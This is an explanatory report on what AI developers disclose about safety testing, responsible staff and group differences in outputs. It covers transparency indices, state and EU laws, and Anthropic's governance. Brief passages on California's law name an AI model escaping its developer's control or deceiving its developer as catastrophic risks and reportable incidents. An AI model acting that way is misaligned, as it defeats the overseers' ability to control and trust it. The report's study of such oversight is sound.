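# What AI developers disclose about responsible staff, pre-release testing and uneven outputs

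## What do AI developers publish about their own systems?

Governance reporting is what an AI developer publishes about how it manages, tests and takes responsibility for its systems. Most of these developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, that train foundation models. These are large general-purpose models that people use through a chatbot or that other firms build into their own products. Outsiders depend heavily on what these companies choose to publish. Most public data on model safety comes from the developers' own testing, according to *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, a December 2026 news article from iAfrica.

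AI developers publish overlapping documents under many names. Model cards and system cards describe a product, while frontier frameworks, risk reports and company-wide responsible-AI reports deal more with how the company behaves.

### From model cards to system cards

The model card is the oldest of these. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) and presented it at a conference in January 2019. They objected that developers released models with almost no information about where the models would fail, so the people affected were the first to find out. One of their examples was Joy Buolamwini, an MIT graduate student who discovered that commercial face recognition systems did not detect her face. She and other researchers then measured how much worse such systems did on darker-skinned women.

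"Model Cards for Model Reporting" proposes that developers release a one- or two-page record, called a model card, with each model. The card states who built the model and when, what it should and should not be used for, how well it performs, on which data, and with what caveats. Mitchell and colleagues cared most about disaggregated results, which are test results reported separately for each group of people, and for combinations such as age and sex, instead of as one average. They intended the cards for many readers, including engineers choosing a model, policymakers, and people whom a model's output might affect. They wrote that a card should not oblige a company to reveal proprietary training techniques, and they accepted that details of the training data might be impossible to provide.

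The model card format spread, and *Silent Revision* (2026) cites a systematic analysis of 32,111 cards. But the format suited the models of its time. Mitchell and colleagues' two sample cards were for single-purpose models, one that detects smiles in photographs and one that flags toxic comments. A foundation model has thousands of uses, some of them dangerous. *EvalCards* (2025) points out that the original template has a heading for ethical considerations but no dedicated structure for safety evaluations and risk assessments.

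Developers have since put that material into system cards, which are longer documents covering a model and the safeguards around it, such as filters and user monitoring. The developer writes the card, usually for the day of release, and its readers include researchers, business customers, regulators and journalists. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, for example, explained how human reviewers and automated classifiers worked together to catch misuse, and when the company would warn, suspend or ban a user. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which scored 13 companies' disclosures, found the card for o3, a later OpenAI model, much sparser on the same subject.

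Developers use different names for these documents. For Gemini 2.5, Google published a model card and a technical report. Readers also can't infer much about a document's contents from its existence. Many of the companies that Wan and colleagues examined publish a card or a technical report, but six of the 13, including Google and OpenAI, earned no points for basic information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture.

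### Documents about the company

A frontier framework is a developer's standing policy on severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. In it, the company names the dangers it tests for, the thresholds at which it will act, and who decides. The company publishes the framework once, rather than with each release, and revises it from time to time. It is written mainly for regulators, safety researchers and other developers. Google calls its version the Frontier Safety Framework. Companies can revise their frameworks without announcing it, and *Silent Revision* examines these undisclosed changes.

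In a risk report, a developer applies a policy of this kind to the evidence available at a given date. The report is written around a release or on a schedule, and in it the developer explains how large it thinks the severe risks from its models are, which safeguards it relies on, and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. It best suits regulators and outside reviewers who want the reasoning behind a decision as well as the test scores.

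Company-wide responsible-AI reports look more like the sustainability reports that large firms have long produced. Companies typically issue them once a year for investors, customers, governments and the general public, and describe their policies, committees and training programmes across all their products. In *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) criticise companies for often reporting on the programmes they have in place, when readers more often need to know where the real risks lie and who in management and on the board is responsible for them. Wallace works for Partnership on AI, a non-profit that has drafted its own disclosure recommendations, and the organisation is one of Allison-Hope's clients, so both have a stake in better corporate reporting. They are still right that some readers want to know about the model, some about the system and some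 about the corporation, and that no single report will satisfy all of them.

Companies also publish other documents, such as Anthropic's threat intelligence reports on misuse it has disrupted. The law has begun to specify some of what developers must publish. California's Senate Bill 53, in effect since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish a transparency report when they release a frontier model, and a system card may serve as that report.

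The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, warns in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) that the value of cards and frameworks depends on the quality and completeness of what companies put into them. Quality here largely means how much a statement about testing lets a reader check, which varies from one statement to another.

### Four levels of disclosure

IBM's Granite models, a family of language models for businesses, supply an example at every level.

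The least informative kind of disclosure is a general assurance. For example, IBM advertises Granite as "built with security, safety and governance at their core". "We test for safety" is similar. It doesn't specify a test, so a reader could not observe anything that would be evidence against it.

A description of the test is more useful. IBM named its test, ATTAQ, in the material it submitted to Wan and colleagues. ATTAQ is a collection of questions written to draw harmful answers out of a model, and IBM listed seven kinds of harm: explicit content, deception, discrimination, harmful information, violence, substance abuse and leaks of personal information. A reader can judge from this whether the test fits a given purpose, but not how the model performed. A bank worried about cyberattacks, for example, would notice that the list has no separate category for them.

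IBM also published the model's scores, which ranged from 0.81 for leaks of personal information to 0.87 for deception, on a scale where higher is better. Readers can use such scores to see where a model is weakest and compare it with its successors, provided they know which version was tested. These scores are for Granite 3.0, but Wan and colleagues set out to assess Granite 3.3.

The most demanding level is a result that an outsider could reproduce. A figure such as 0.81 depends on the wording of the questions, the model's settings and how the grader tells harmful answers from harmless ones. Wan and colleagues therefore count a test as reproducible only if the developer releases both the code and the prompts (the inputs given to the model). IBM was the only one of the 13 companies to do so for tests of risk. Rerunning a narrow test will give the same narrow result, but it lets outsiders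 check that result without relying on the developer's word.

### "Not disclosed" is not "not done"

If a company releases a model without publishing the results of a test, it may have skipped the test, withheld the results, or delayed them until too late to help people decide whether to use the model. Outsiders cannot tell which. The scoring by Wan and colleagues combines these cases by design, giving a company the point for risk evaluation only if it both tests for risks before release and discloses the findings at release. Four companies earned the point. The other nine scored zero, which does not show which part of the requirement they missed.

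In 2025, Google was significantly late in publishing the model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5, which drew scrutiny from British lawmakers, and Meta released no technical report for Llama 4, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). These reporting failures are not evidence that either company did not test its model.

A company can clear up the ambiguity with one sentence, and some do. In the 2025 scoring, Amazon acknowledged that it does not publicly disclose the answers to 33 of the 100 questions. In 2024, several companies explicitly stated that they used no human labour to create training data. IBM and Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, said they lack information from their customers on how intensively those customers use the models. Wan and colleagues give credit for such an answer if the company names the party that holds the information.

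Researchers can also fail to find information that a company has published. For six companies that submitted nothing, the researchers searched public sources themselves and had an AI agent do the same. The agent found relevant information that the human team had missed on an average of 13 questions per company, and missed information that the team had found on eight. Any outside count of what companies disclose will contain some such errors.

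### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Wan and colleagues' scoring is the third edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI), the main attempt to measure how much developers disclose. Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT released it on 9 December 2025. It was still the current edition in October 2026, when the Brazilian magazine Exame reported on it in *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026).

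The index consists of 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. Thirty-four concern what goes into a model, such as data, computing power and cost. Thirty cover the model itself, including its capabilities, risks and release, and 36 cover what happens afterwards, from usage policies to the reporting of incidents. The team contacted 23 companies. Seven submitted reports on their flagship models, and the team compiled reports for six more that it considered too important to leave out. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined, so the 13 companies are only part of the industry.

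Two members of the team independently scored every indicator for every company. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions and settled the other 138 by discussion. Each company then had a week to respond to its draft scores, and these exchanges raised the average score by nearly ten points.

| Company | Model scored | Who prepared the report | Score, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | Company | 95 |
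| Writer | Palmyra X5 | Company | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | Jamba 1.6 | Company | 66 |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | FMTI team | 46 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | Company | 41 |
| Amazon | Nova Premier | Company | 39 |
| OpenAI | o3 | Company | 35 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | FMTI team | 32 |
| Meta | Llama 4 | Company | 31 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | FMTI team | 26 |
| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3 | FMTI team | 18 |
| Midjourney | Midjourney V7 | FMTI team | 14 |
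| xAI | Grok 3 | FMTI team | 14 |

The companies' average score is 40.69, which some accounts give as 40 and others as 41. Companies disclose least about what goes into their models, where they average 9.2 points out of 34. Even in that category, IBM earned all 34 points, while Midjourney and Mistral earned none. Wan and colleagues conclude from such gaps that disclosure is largely each company's choice.

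Companies that wrote their own reports also scored higher, averaging 54 points against 25 for the others. This is partly because a company can use its report to publish facts that no search would have found. But the companies that didn't write reports also seem to be less open in general. On six indicators that depend on something inherently public, such as a change log or open model weights, they averaged 3.5 points against 4.6 for those that did.

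The average score in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) is not directly comparable with the 2024 average of 58, although Exame's headline said transparency was plummeting. Of the 100 indicators in the 2025 edition, 55 are new, 36 are reworked from older ones and nine are unchanged. The scoring is also stricter. A developer could once earn a point for a loose description of what its model can do, but now it has to list the capabilities it specifically optimised for in the later stages of training. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI were included for the first time and averaged 21.5; without them, the 2025 average would be about 49. By the index's count, 74% of the companies contacted in 2024 agreed to submit reports, compared with 30% in 2025.

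Some of the decline does reflect companies disclosing less. AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data in 2024 but withheld it in 2025, and OpenAI stopped naming the provider of its computing power. Of the nine companies in both editions, seven lost points, with Meta falling from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18, while IBM and Writer gained. The index therefore supports the claim that several large developers now disclose less than they did, but not that the industry became 17 points less transparent in a year.

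Any such score also depends on the questions asked. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, includes a transparency score based on 21 questions drawn from the documentation criteria of the EU's AI Act. The 39 models it covers average 26.9 points out of 42, or 64%, and two of Meta's Llama 3.2 models reach 31, near the top. On the FMTI, Llama 4 got 31 out of 100. The two scores cover different models as well as different questions, but readers would get a very different picture of Meta depending on which one they saw.

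None of this measures safety, so a company that published alarming test results in full would still score well on the FMTI. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank, tries to grade safety practice more directly. In its index, seven researchers and governance experts assess nine companies on matters such as risk assessment and current harms. Anthropic came first in the July 2026 edition with a C+, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. These graders also relied on public data and what the companies told them, and Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not answer their survey.

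## What must developers publish by law, and what is voluntary?

The main laws that require AI developers to report on their models come from California, New York, Illinois and the European Union. The three American states require developers to publish short accounts of how they handle extreme risks. The EU requires much more detailed documents, but most of them go to a regulator or business customers. None of these laws requires the developer of a general-purpose model to tell the public who made a safety decision, or whether the model's outputs differ between groups of people.

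### California's SB 53

In 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a broader bill on the largest AI models, and convened a working group to advise on a replacement. He signed the result, SB 53, on 29 September 2025. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for legislators shortly before the final vote, calls the bill's approach "very light-touch" and says it uses transparency to hold developers accountable.

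The law covers "frontier developers". AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the statute in an online archive of AI laws, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. Most of the law's requirements apply to "large" frontier developers, those that, with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

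Those demands concern catastrophic risk, which the statute defines narrowly as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in property damage. The model must do this by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. A chatbot that gives worse medical answers to women than to men is outside this definition, however many people use it. So are most of the harms in IBM's ATTAQ test, such as discrimination and explicit content.

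A large frontier developer must publish a frontier framework on its website and then follow it. The framework has to describe how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and assesses whether a model has reached them, which safeguards it then applies, and how it reviews both before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house. It must also cover:

- the use of outside assessors
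- national and international standards
- the security of unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model
- the response to serious incidents
- risks from the company's own use of its models
- the company's rules for updating the framework
- the internal governance that is supposed to make all this happen

The law doesn't specify how good any of this has to be. A company sets its own thresholds and decides whether outsiders test its models, and it complies as long as it explains its approach. But it breaks the law if it then fails to follow its own framework. This makes voluntary promises binding, which gives cautious legal departments a reason to promise less.

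The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. California law therefore now covers quiet edits of the kind that *Silent Revision* examined, at least when they are material.

Developers must also publish a transparency report for each new or substantially modified frontier model by the day of release. Smaller frontier developers don't have to include test results. Their reports must give the company's website and a way to contact the company, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use.

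Large developers must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, how much third-party evaluators took part, and the other steps they took under the framework. Because the law requires only summaries, a company can comply without publishing the prompts, code or settings that an outsider would need to repeat a test.

A developer must publish a transparency report when it makes a model available to third parties for use, but not when only its own staff use the model, even if it is the company's most capable. For internal use, California requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company sets. Frontier developers of any size must also report critical safety incidents to that office within 15 days of discovering them. These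 include loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. If there is an imminent danger to life, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The public does not see the internal-use summaries or the incident reports, because both are exempt from the state's public records law. An earlier version of the bill would have made the internal-use assessments public. Legislators removed that requirement, along with a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, to address opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

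### What companies may black out

A developer may redact the documents it publishes under SB 53 when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. In the published version, it must describe the kind of information it removed and why, "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". It must also keep the removed text for five years.

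This is more demanding than ordinary corporate silence, because a reader can at least see that something is missing. It also helps separate "not disclosed" from "not done", since a developer that redacts a test result has to acknowledge the redaction. The weakness is that the company judges its own case. The statute has no procedure for approving redactions in advance and does not oblige the company to send the state a clean copy. A company can also avoid redacting by writing a vaguer summary in the first place. (Whether companies' reasons for withholding information are sound is a separate matter from whether the law allows them.)

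New York and Illinois copied these rules almost word for word. In the EU, by contrast, the regulator sees nearly everything and the public sees much less.

### The EU's AI Act and Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose AI models, roughly what American laws call foundation models. It has no revenue threshold, so it covers many more companies than SB 53. The European Commission's *Article 53*, the official online text of the main provision, sets out what providers must document and for whom.

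The fullest document is the technical documentation that each provider must keep on its model. It includes how the provider trained and tested the model and what its evaluations found, and the provider must give it to the Commission's AI Office or a national authority on request. The provider must give separate information to downstream providers, the businesses that build the model into their own products. This information must give them a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do, and enough detail to meet their own legal duties, but the model's provider can still protect its trade secrets.

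Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires providers to publish a summary of the content used to train their model, following an AI Office template, but does not require them to publish test results. Providers of free and open-source models don't have to prepare the documents meant for regulators and downstream developers, but they must still publish the training summary. They lose this exemption if their model poses what the Act calls systemic risk.

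Developers of models with systemic risk have further duties under the Act. It presumes that a model has the capabilities for this category if its developer trained it with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) details what developers of these general-purpose AI (GPAI) models should do. Signing the Code is voluntary, but the legal duties apply either way, and a company that doesn't sign has to show the Commission that it complies by some other adequate means.

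Signatories must write a Model Report before they put a systemic-risk model on the market. The report goes well beyond what SB 53 requires. The company must explain in detail why it considers the risks acceptable, what safety margins it used, and under what foreseeable conditions its argument would no longer hold. It must also describe how it decided to go ahead and whether outside evaluators influenced that decision. The report must include the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a user types anything.

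The report must contain all the evaluation results that bear on systemic risk, along with the tasks, the scoring methods, the effort made to draw out the model's full abilities, and comparisons with human performance where these exist. The company must attach at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Random selection prevents the company from picking the samples that make its model look safest. The AI Office can then ask for more samples. The company must also describe the access and resources that its internal testers had, and either give the same information for external evaluators or have them send it directly to the AI Office. If it used no external evaluators, it must justify that.

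The AI Office receives this report without redactions, except where national security law requires them. The company must normally provide the report by the time the model goes on the market. It may take up to 15 more business days if it sends an interim version and the AI Office accepts that the company is acting in good faith. For its most capable models, the company must update the report at least every six months, with some exceptions.

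The public has no such right of access. Measure 10.2 of the Code commits signatories to publishing a summary of the report, but only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may leave out sensitive commercial information. The Code's separate transparency chapter encourages companies to publish ordinary model documentation but does not require it. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* notes that companies should keep this documentation for at least ten years and provide it to the AI Office and downstream users on request.

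The Code is also more specific than the state laws about who should be responsible. Under Measure 8.1, a company can meet its commitment by giving a board committee oversight of systemic risk and making senior executives, such as the head of research, responsible for managing it. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, must monitor the work and must not also run research or product development. An internal audit chief or someone similar reports to the board on whether the arrangements are adequate. These rules cover how a company is organised and do not require it to publish the names of the people in these posts.

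### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 and signed an amendment negotiated with lawmakers on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's summary. The amendment replaced the original text with one that closely follows California's law, including its thresholds, its definition of catastrophic risk and the contents of the transparency report.

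New York's law differs from California's mostly in what developers must tell the state. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The statement lists the company's main owners and the names and contact details of three people who will answer the government's questions. The office will publish a list of the companies that have filed but must leave out those contacts.

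The filing gives the government the name of someone at the company, but that person need not be accountable for safety. The company could choose a lawyer or a government relations manager who had no part in any safety decision. Illinois requires the same three contacts, while SB 53 does not require a developer to name anyone to the state.

New York's office can consider further reporting or publication requirements if it decides they would promote safety and transparency. The state could therefore require more than California does without passing a new law.

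Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the third state with such a law, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duty to publish a frontier framework begins a year later. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives no separate start date for transparency reports, so the basic version appears to be due from 2027. The start date for large developers' risk summaries is less clear, because they describe assessments made under a framework that Illinois won't require until 2028. They must be in a machine-readable format, which should make it easier for researchers to compare companies.

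SB 315 also restores the independent audit that California dropped. From 2028, large developers must hire an outside auditor each year to check whether they comply with the law's framework and reporting rules. The auditor may see unredacted documents. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The state agencies get the redacted copy too, so the auditor may be the only outsider to see the full text. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) nevertheless treats the three states' laws as versions of one regulatory template, and their rules on what a developer must publish at release are nearly identical.

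The audit report must assess how the company designates and empowers the senior staff responsible for carrying out the rules. This is the closest any of the three states comes to public reporting on responsible people, although the auditor does not have to name them.

| Matter | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible people, by name | Not required | Regulator only (contacts, not decision-makers) | Regulator only (contacts, not decision-makers) | Not required |
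| Description of tests | Public, in summary | Public, in summary | Public, in summary | Regulator only, with a public summary in some cases |
| Test results | Public, in summary | Public, in summary | Public, in summary | Regulator only, with a public summary in some cases |
| Differences between groups | Not required | Not required | Not required | Not required |

The American state laws require public disclosure only from large developers, and only about catastrophic risks. Under these laws, a large developer could measure how often its model insults people, invents legal cases or favours one dialect over another, and publish none of the results.

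The bottom row needs some qualification for the EU. The required technical documentation, listed in the Future of Life Institute's *Annex XI*, includes the methods a provider used to detect bias in its data, where applicable. From this, the regulator can learn how the company looked for bias in the data, but not whether the finished model treats groups differently. The Code does not require a comparison between groups for every model, though one would belong in a Model Report if it helped to explain a systemic risk. Other rules can apply when a company sells a product for a particular purpose, such as hiring or health care.

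### Voluntary reporting and the Hiroshima process

The other information developers publish is largely voluntary. This includes most of what model cards were designed to report, such as disaggregated results, and much of what the Foundation Model Transparency Index counts, such as a model's size and the computing power used to build it. A company can stop publishing these details without breaking any of the state laws, as long as its transparency report still has the required parts.

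Governments have tried to give voluntary reports a common form. In 2023 the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, started the Hiroshima AI Process and agreed a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Since February 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has run a reporting framework based on that code. Organisations that choose to take part fill in a questionnaire, and the OECD publishes their answers.

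The questionnaire's seven parts cover how an organisation identifies and evaluates risks, how it manages them and secures its systems, what it discloses about its models, how it governs itself and handles incidents, how it helps people recognise AI-generated content, what safety research it invests in, and how its work serves wider human interests. The first reports appeared in April 2025, submitted by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several Japanese companies, including Fujitsu and NEC.

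The questions cover more topics than SB 53 does, and a company can use its answers to discuss bias or the committees that approve a release. But the questions are largely open-ended, so one company might name its tests and give figures while another describes its principles, and both would have answered. Readers can compare which subjects each company chose to discuss, but they can't use the reports to rank the companies' models. The reports also describe organisations more than individual models, so they are a poor substitute for a system card.

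### China's rules on services

China's binding rules mainly govern applications. The Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, apply to companies that offer such services to the public in mainland China. They do not cover organisations that develop the technology without offering it to the public there. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and file information about their algorithms with the authorities. Since September 2025, separate rules have required labels on AI-generated content.

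These duties give Chinese regulators information about a service before or around its launch. This is not the same as a public report on a model's severe risks, and a Chinese company that publishes little may still have told its regulator a good deal. The low transparency scores of Alibaba and DeepSeek are therefore weak evidence of how much testing either company did or what it filed with the state.

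### Penalties and enforcement

Only California's Attorney General can sue for civil penalties under SB 53, which are capped at $1 million per violation. An earlier version of the bill set the cap at $10 million. The penalties apply only to companies with annual revenues above $500 million, so the maximum for one violation is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. That sum is trivial for the biggest developers, who are likely to worry more about bad publicity or the cost of a lawsuit.

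The penalties apply to a large developer that fails to publish or send a required document, makes a false or misleading statement about its risks or its framework, fails to report an incident, or doesn't follow its own framework. A reasonable, good-faith statement is not a violation, even if it turns out to be wrong. Smaller frontier developers must still publish the basic transparency report, but these penalties don't apply to them.

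The Attorney General is unlikely to spot most violations from the published documents alone, because a summary can look complete even if the company never ran the assessment it describes. SB 53 therefore protects employees who work on critical safety risks if they report a violation, or a specific and substantial danger to the public, to the Attorney General or a federal authority. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and monthly updates on any investigation. An earlier version of the bill gave contractors the same protection, but it was removed before the final vote.

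In New York and Illinois, the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Operating without a current disclosure statement can cost a further $1,000 a day. Neither law lets private individuals sue. Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

The EU can impose much larger fines. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also request documents and information without first proving a violation, and can fine a company just for supplying incorrect information in reply. Much of this supervision is not public, because the Act bars officials from disclosing trade secrets and other confidential information.

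Official reports on incidents will be similarly limited. California's Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, starting on 1 January 2027. New York's first report is due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. In all three states, the reports must anonymise and combine the information about incidents, so they may show how many serious incidents developers have disclosed but not which developers had them.

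## Do developers name the people responsible for safety decisions?

AI developers usually publish the job titles and committees involved in deciding whether to release a model, but not the name of the person who made the decision. The names of the board members who oversee that person are easier to find, but they tend to appear in press announcements and stock market filings rather than in safety documents.

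If a company writes that a safety committee reviews every model, outsiders can't tell who sits on the committee or whether it can refuse a release. A job title is more informative because it assigns the duty to one post, but the post may be vacant, or its holder may also run the product under review. If the company names the person responsible, journalists and legislators can question that person and find out what else they do at the company.

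Readers also need to know what role the person played. An adviser gives an opinion that the decision-maker can ignore. Someone who signs a document vouches for its accuracy and may be personally liable if it is false. One executive may advise, decide and sign, but a company can also describe its advisers at length without saying clearly who makes the final decision.

### Who decides at Anthropic

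Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its frontier framework, describes the company's decision process in some detail. The version described here took effect on 8 July 2026. In-house experts assess the risks from the company's models and draft a risk report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. Other staff look for gaps in the argument, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments. The draft and comments then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy. They decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether development or release plans that depend on it can go ahead.

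The chief executive is Dario Amodei. The policy's governance section lists the officer's duties but doesn't name the officer. In October 2024, Anthropic announced that Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, was taking over the post from Sam McCandlish, another co-founder. To identify the current officer, someone reading the 2026 policy would have to know about that announcement and check whether Kaplan still had the job.

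The name matters because the officer approves decisions to develop or release models, interprets the policy, reviews major contracts, makes sure the work has enough resources, and receives staff reports of possible violations. The officer and the chief executive also propose any changes to the policy, which the board approves. The EU's Code of Practice bars the executive who monitors risk from running research at the same time, but the governance section doesn't set this limit for the officer.

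Anthropic also does not explain what happens if the officer and the chief executive disagree, or if the officer leaves. It promises to "maintain the position", which is a weaker commitment than keeping it filled. If the position were vacant for a few months, outsiders might never find out.

Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust normally learn of a decision after the two executives have made it. The trust is an independent body of five trustees with no financial stake in the company. The board and the trust must approve a risk report only if "marginal risk" played a major role in the decision to go ahead. The marginal risk argument is that a company's own models add little danger because other developers' models already pose similar risks. A company losing ground to its rivals would find that argument tempting, so a second check here is sensible. But the policy's procedures don't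 specify who judges whether the argument played a major role, and in practice it may well be the same two executives.

Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to request an external review of a risk report, and it must approve the choice of reviewers, according to the log of changes to the policy (Anthropic, 2026). Without a request, Anthropic has to arrange a review only if it has heavily redacted a report on a "highly capable" model. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* calls that threshold "a very high bar". A model can meet it by, for example, being able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The reviewers can publish their disagreements, but they can't block a release.

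### What staff can do

Employees may be the only people who know that an executive skipped a required step. Anthropic lets them report possible violations of its Responsible Scaling Policy anonymously and choose who receives the complaint. The choices include at least one executive who does not report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. The governance section has no such rule for complaints about the chief executive, who makes the same decisions as the officer.

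The board receives an update on these reports every quarter, whether or not the company has substantiated them. Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement clauses to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. Anthropic (2026) lists two further channels on its transparency hub, one for emergencies involving harmful use of its services and one for general safety suggestions.

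According to the hub, the Responsible Scaling Policy is voluntary. To comply with California's SB 53, Anthropic uses a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published in December 2025. The law's duty to follow a published framework therefore probably applies to that document. Unless Anthropic has made the same promises there, California may be unable to penalise it just for releasing a model without the officer's approval.

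### Other developers

Most large developers publish little about how their teams are organised. In the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, Wan and colleagues found that only AI21 Labs, IBM and Writer disclosed an organisation chart for the teams behind their flagship models. All three sell mainly to businesses, whose purchasing departments tend to ask suppliers for this kind of information. Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI did not disclose a chart.

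The three companies that published an organisation chart have disclosed more about their structure than their larger competitors, but they have not necessarily named an accountable person. A chart can show which teams built and tested a model, and whether both report to the same executive, but it may not show who approved the release.

Wan and colleagues have a plausible explanation for why the largest companies don't do more. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and ranked in the middle of the index. The researchers suggest that such companies want to avoid a very low ranking but gain little from a very high one. If they are right, these companies have no particular reason to stand out by publishing an organisation chart.

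The frameworks of other leading developers have also identified decision-makers by title or committee. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the chief executive or a designee made the final decision. An internal Safety Advisory Group gave recommendations, but the company's leaders could act without its recommendations, and the board could reverse the decision. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 assigned internal councils to approve the company's response when a model came close to a dangerous capability. Microsoft's framework from the same month gave the final decision on high-risk models to executive officers or their delegates.

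None of these three documents named the people responsible, and the companies may have changed the arrangements since. The phrase "executive officers or their delegates" is particularly vague, because a delegate could be almost anyone. OpenAI's wording did let readers work out who was responsible, because its chief executive is well known.

At OpenAI, as at Anthropic, the people who oversee safety decisions are easier to identify than the staff who advise on them. OpenAI announced in September 2024 that Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, would chair its board's safety and security committee. It did not similarly announce each member of the Safety Advisory Group, whose recommendations the committee would review.

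### Names in Anthropic's prospectus

Companies that sell shares to the public have to tell investors who runs them, which gives outsiders another way to find names. Anthropic published its prospectus, the document describing the business to potential shareholders, on 26 October 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic points to AI dangers, soaring sales in IPO filing*.

The prospectus shows that Anthropic's board has a two-member safety and risk committee. According to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on KSL, the members are Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former official in Donald Trump's White House. Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, is the lead independent director, and Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health, chairs the trust.

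When the trust appointed Narasimhan to the board, Anthropic emphasised that he had overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines in a heavily regulated industry. That experience is relevant to deciding whether a risky product is ready for release. But neither he nor Liddell is an AI researcher, so they must depend heavily on what Anthropic's staff tell them. Under the Responsible Scaling Policy, the power of approval also belongs to the whole board, and the governance section gives their committee no separate role.

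The prospectus discloses more about who has power over these overseers. The trust can elect and remove a majority of the directors. It cannot directly dismiss Amodei, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, so it would have to act through the directors it chooses. The seven co-founders together have 50.1% of the votes on most other shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors.

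International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* lists the company's seven co-founders: Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Both people Anthropic had announced as Responsible Scaling Officer by 2024 are on the list. Readers can consider how being a co-founder might affect the officer's decisions only because they know the names. A co-founder may find it easier than an ordinary employee to refuse the chief executive, having less reason to fear dismissal. But a co-founder also shares control of the company with the chief executive and has a large interest in its success.

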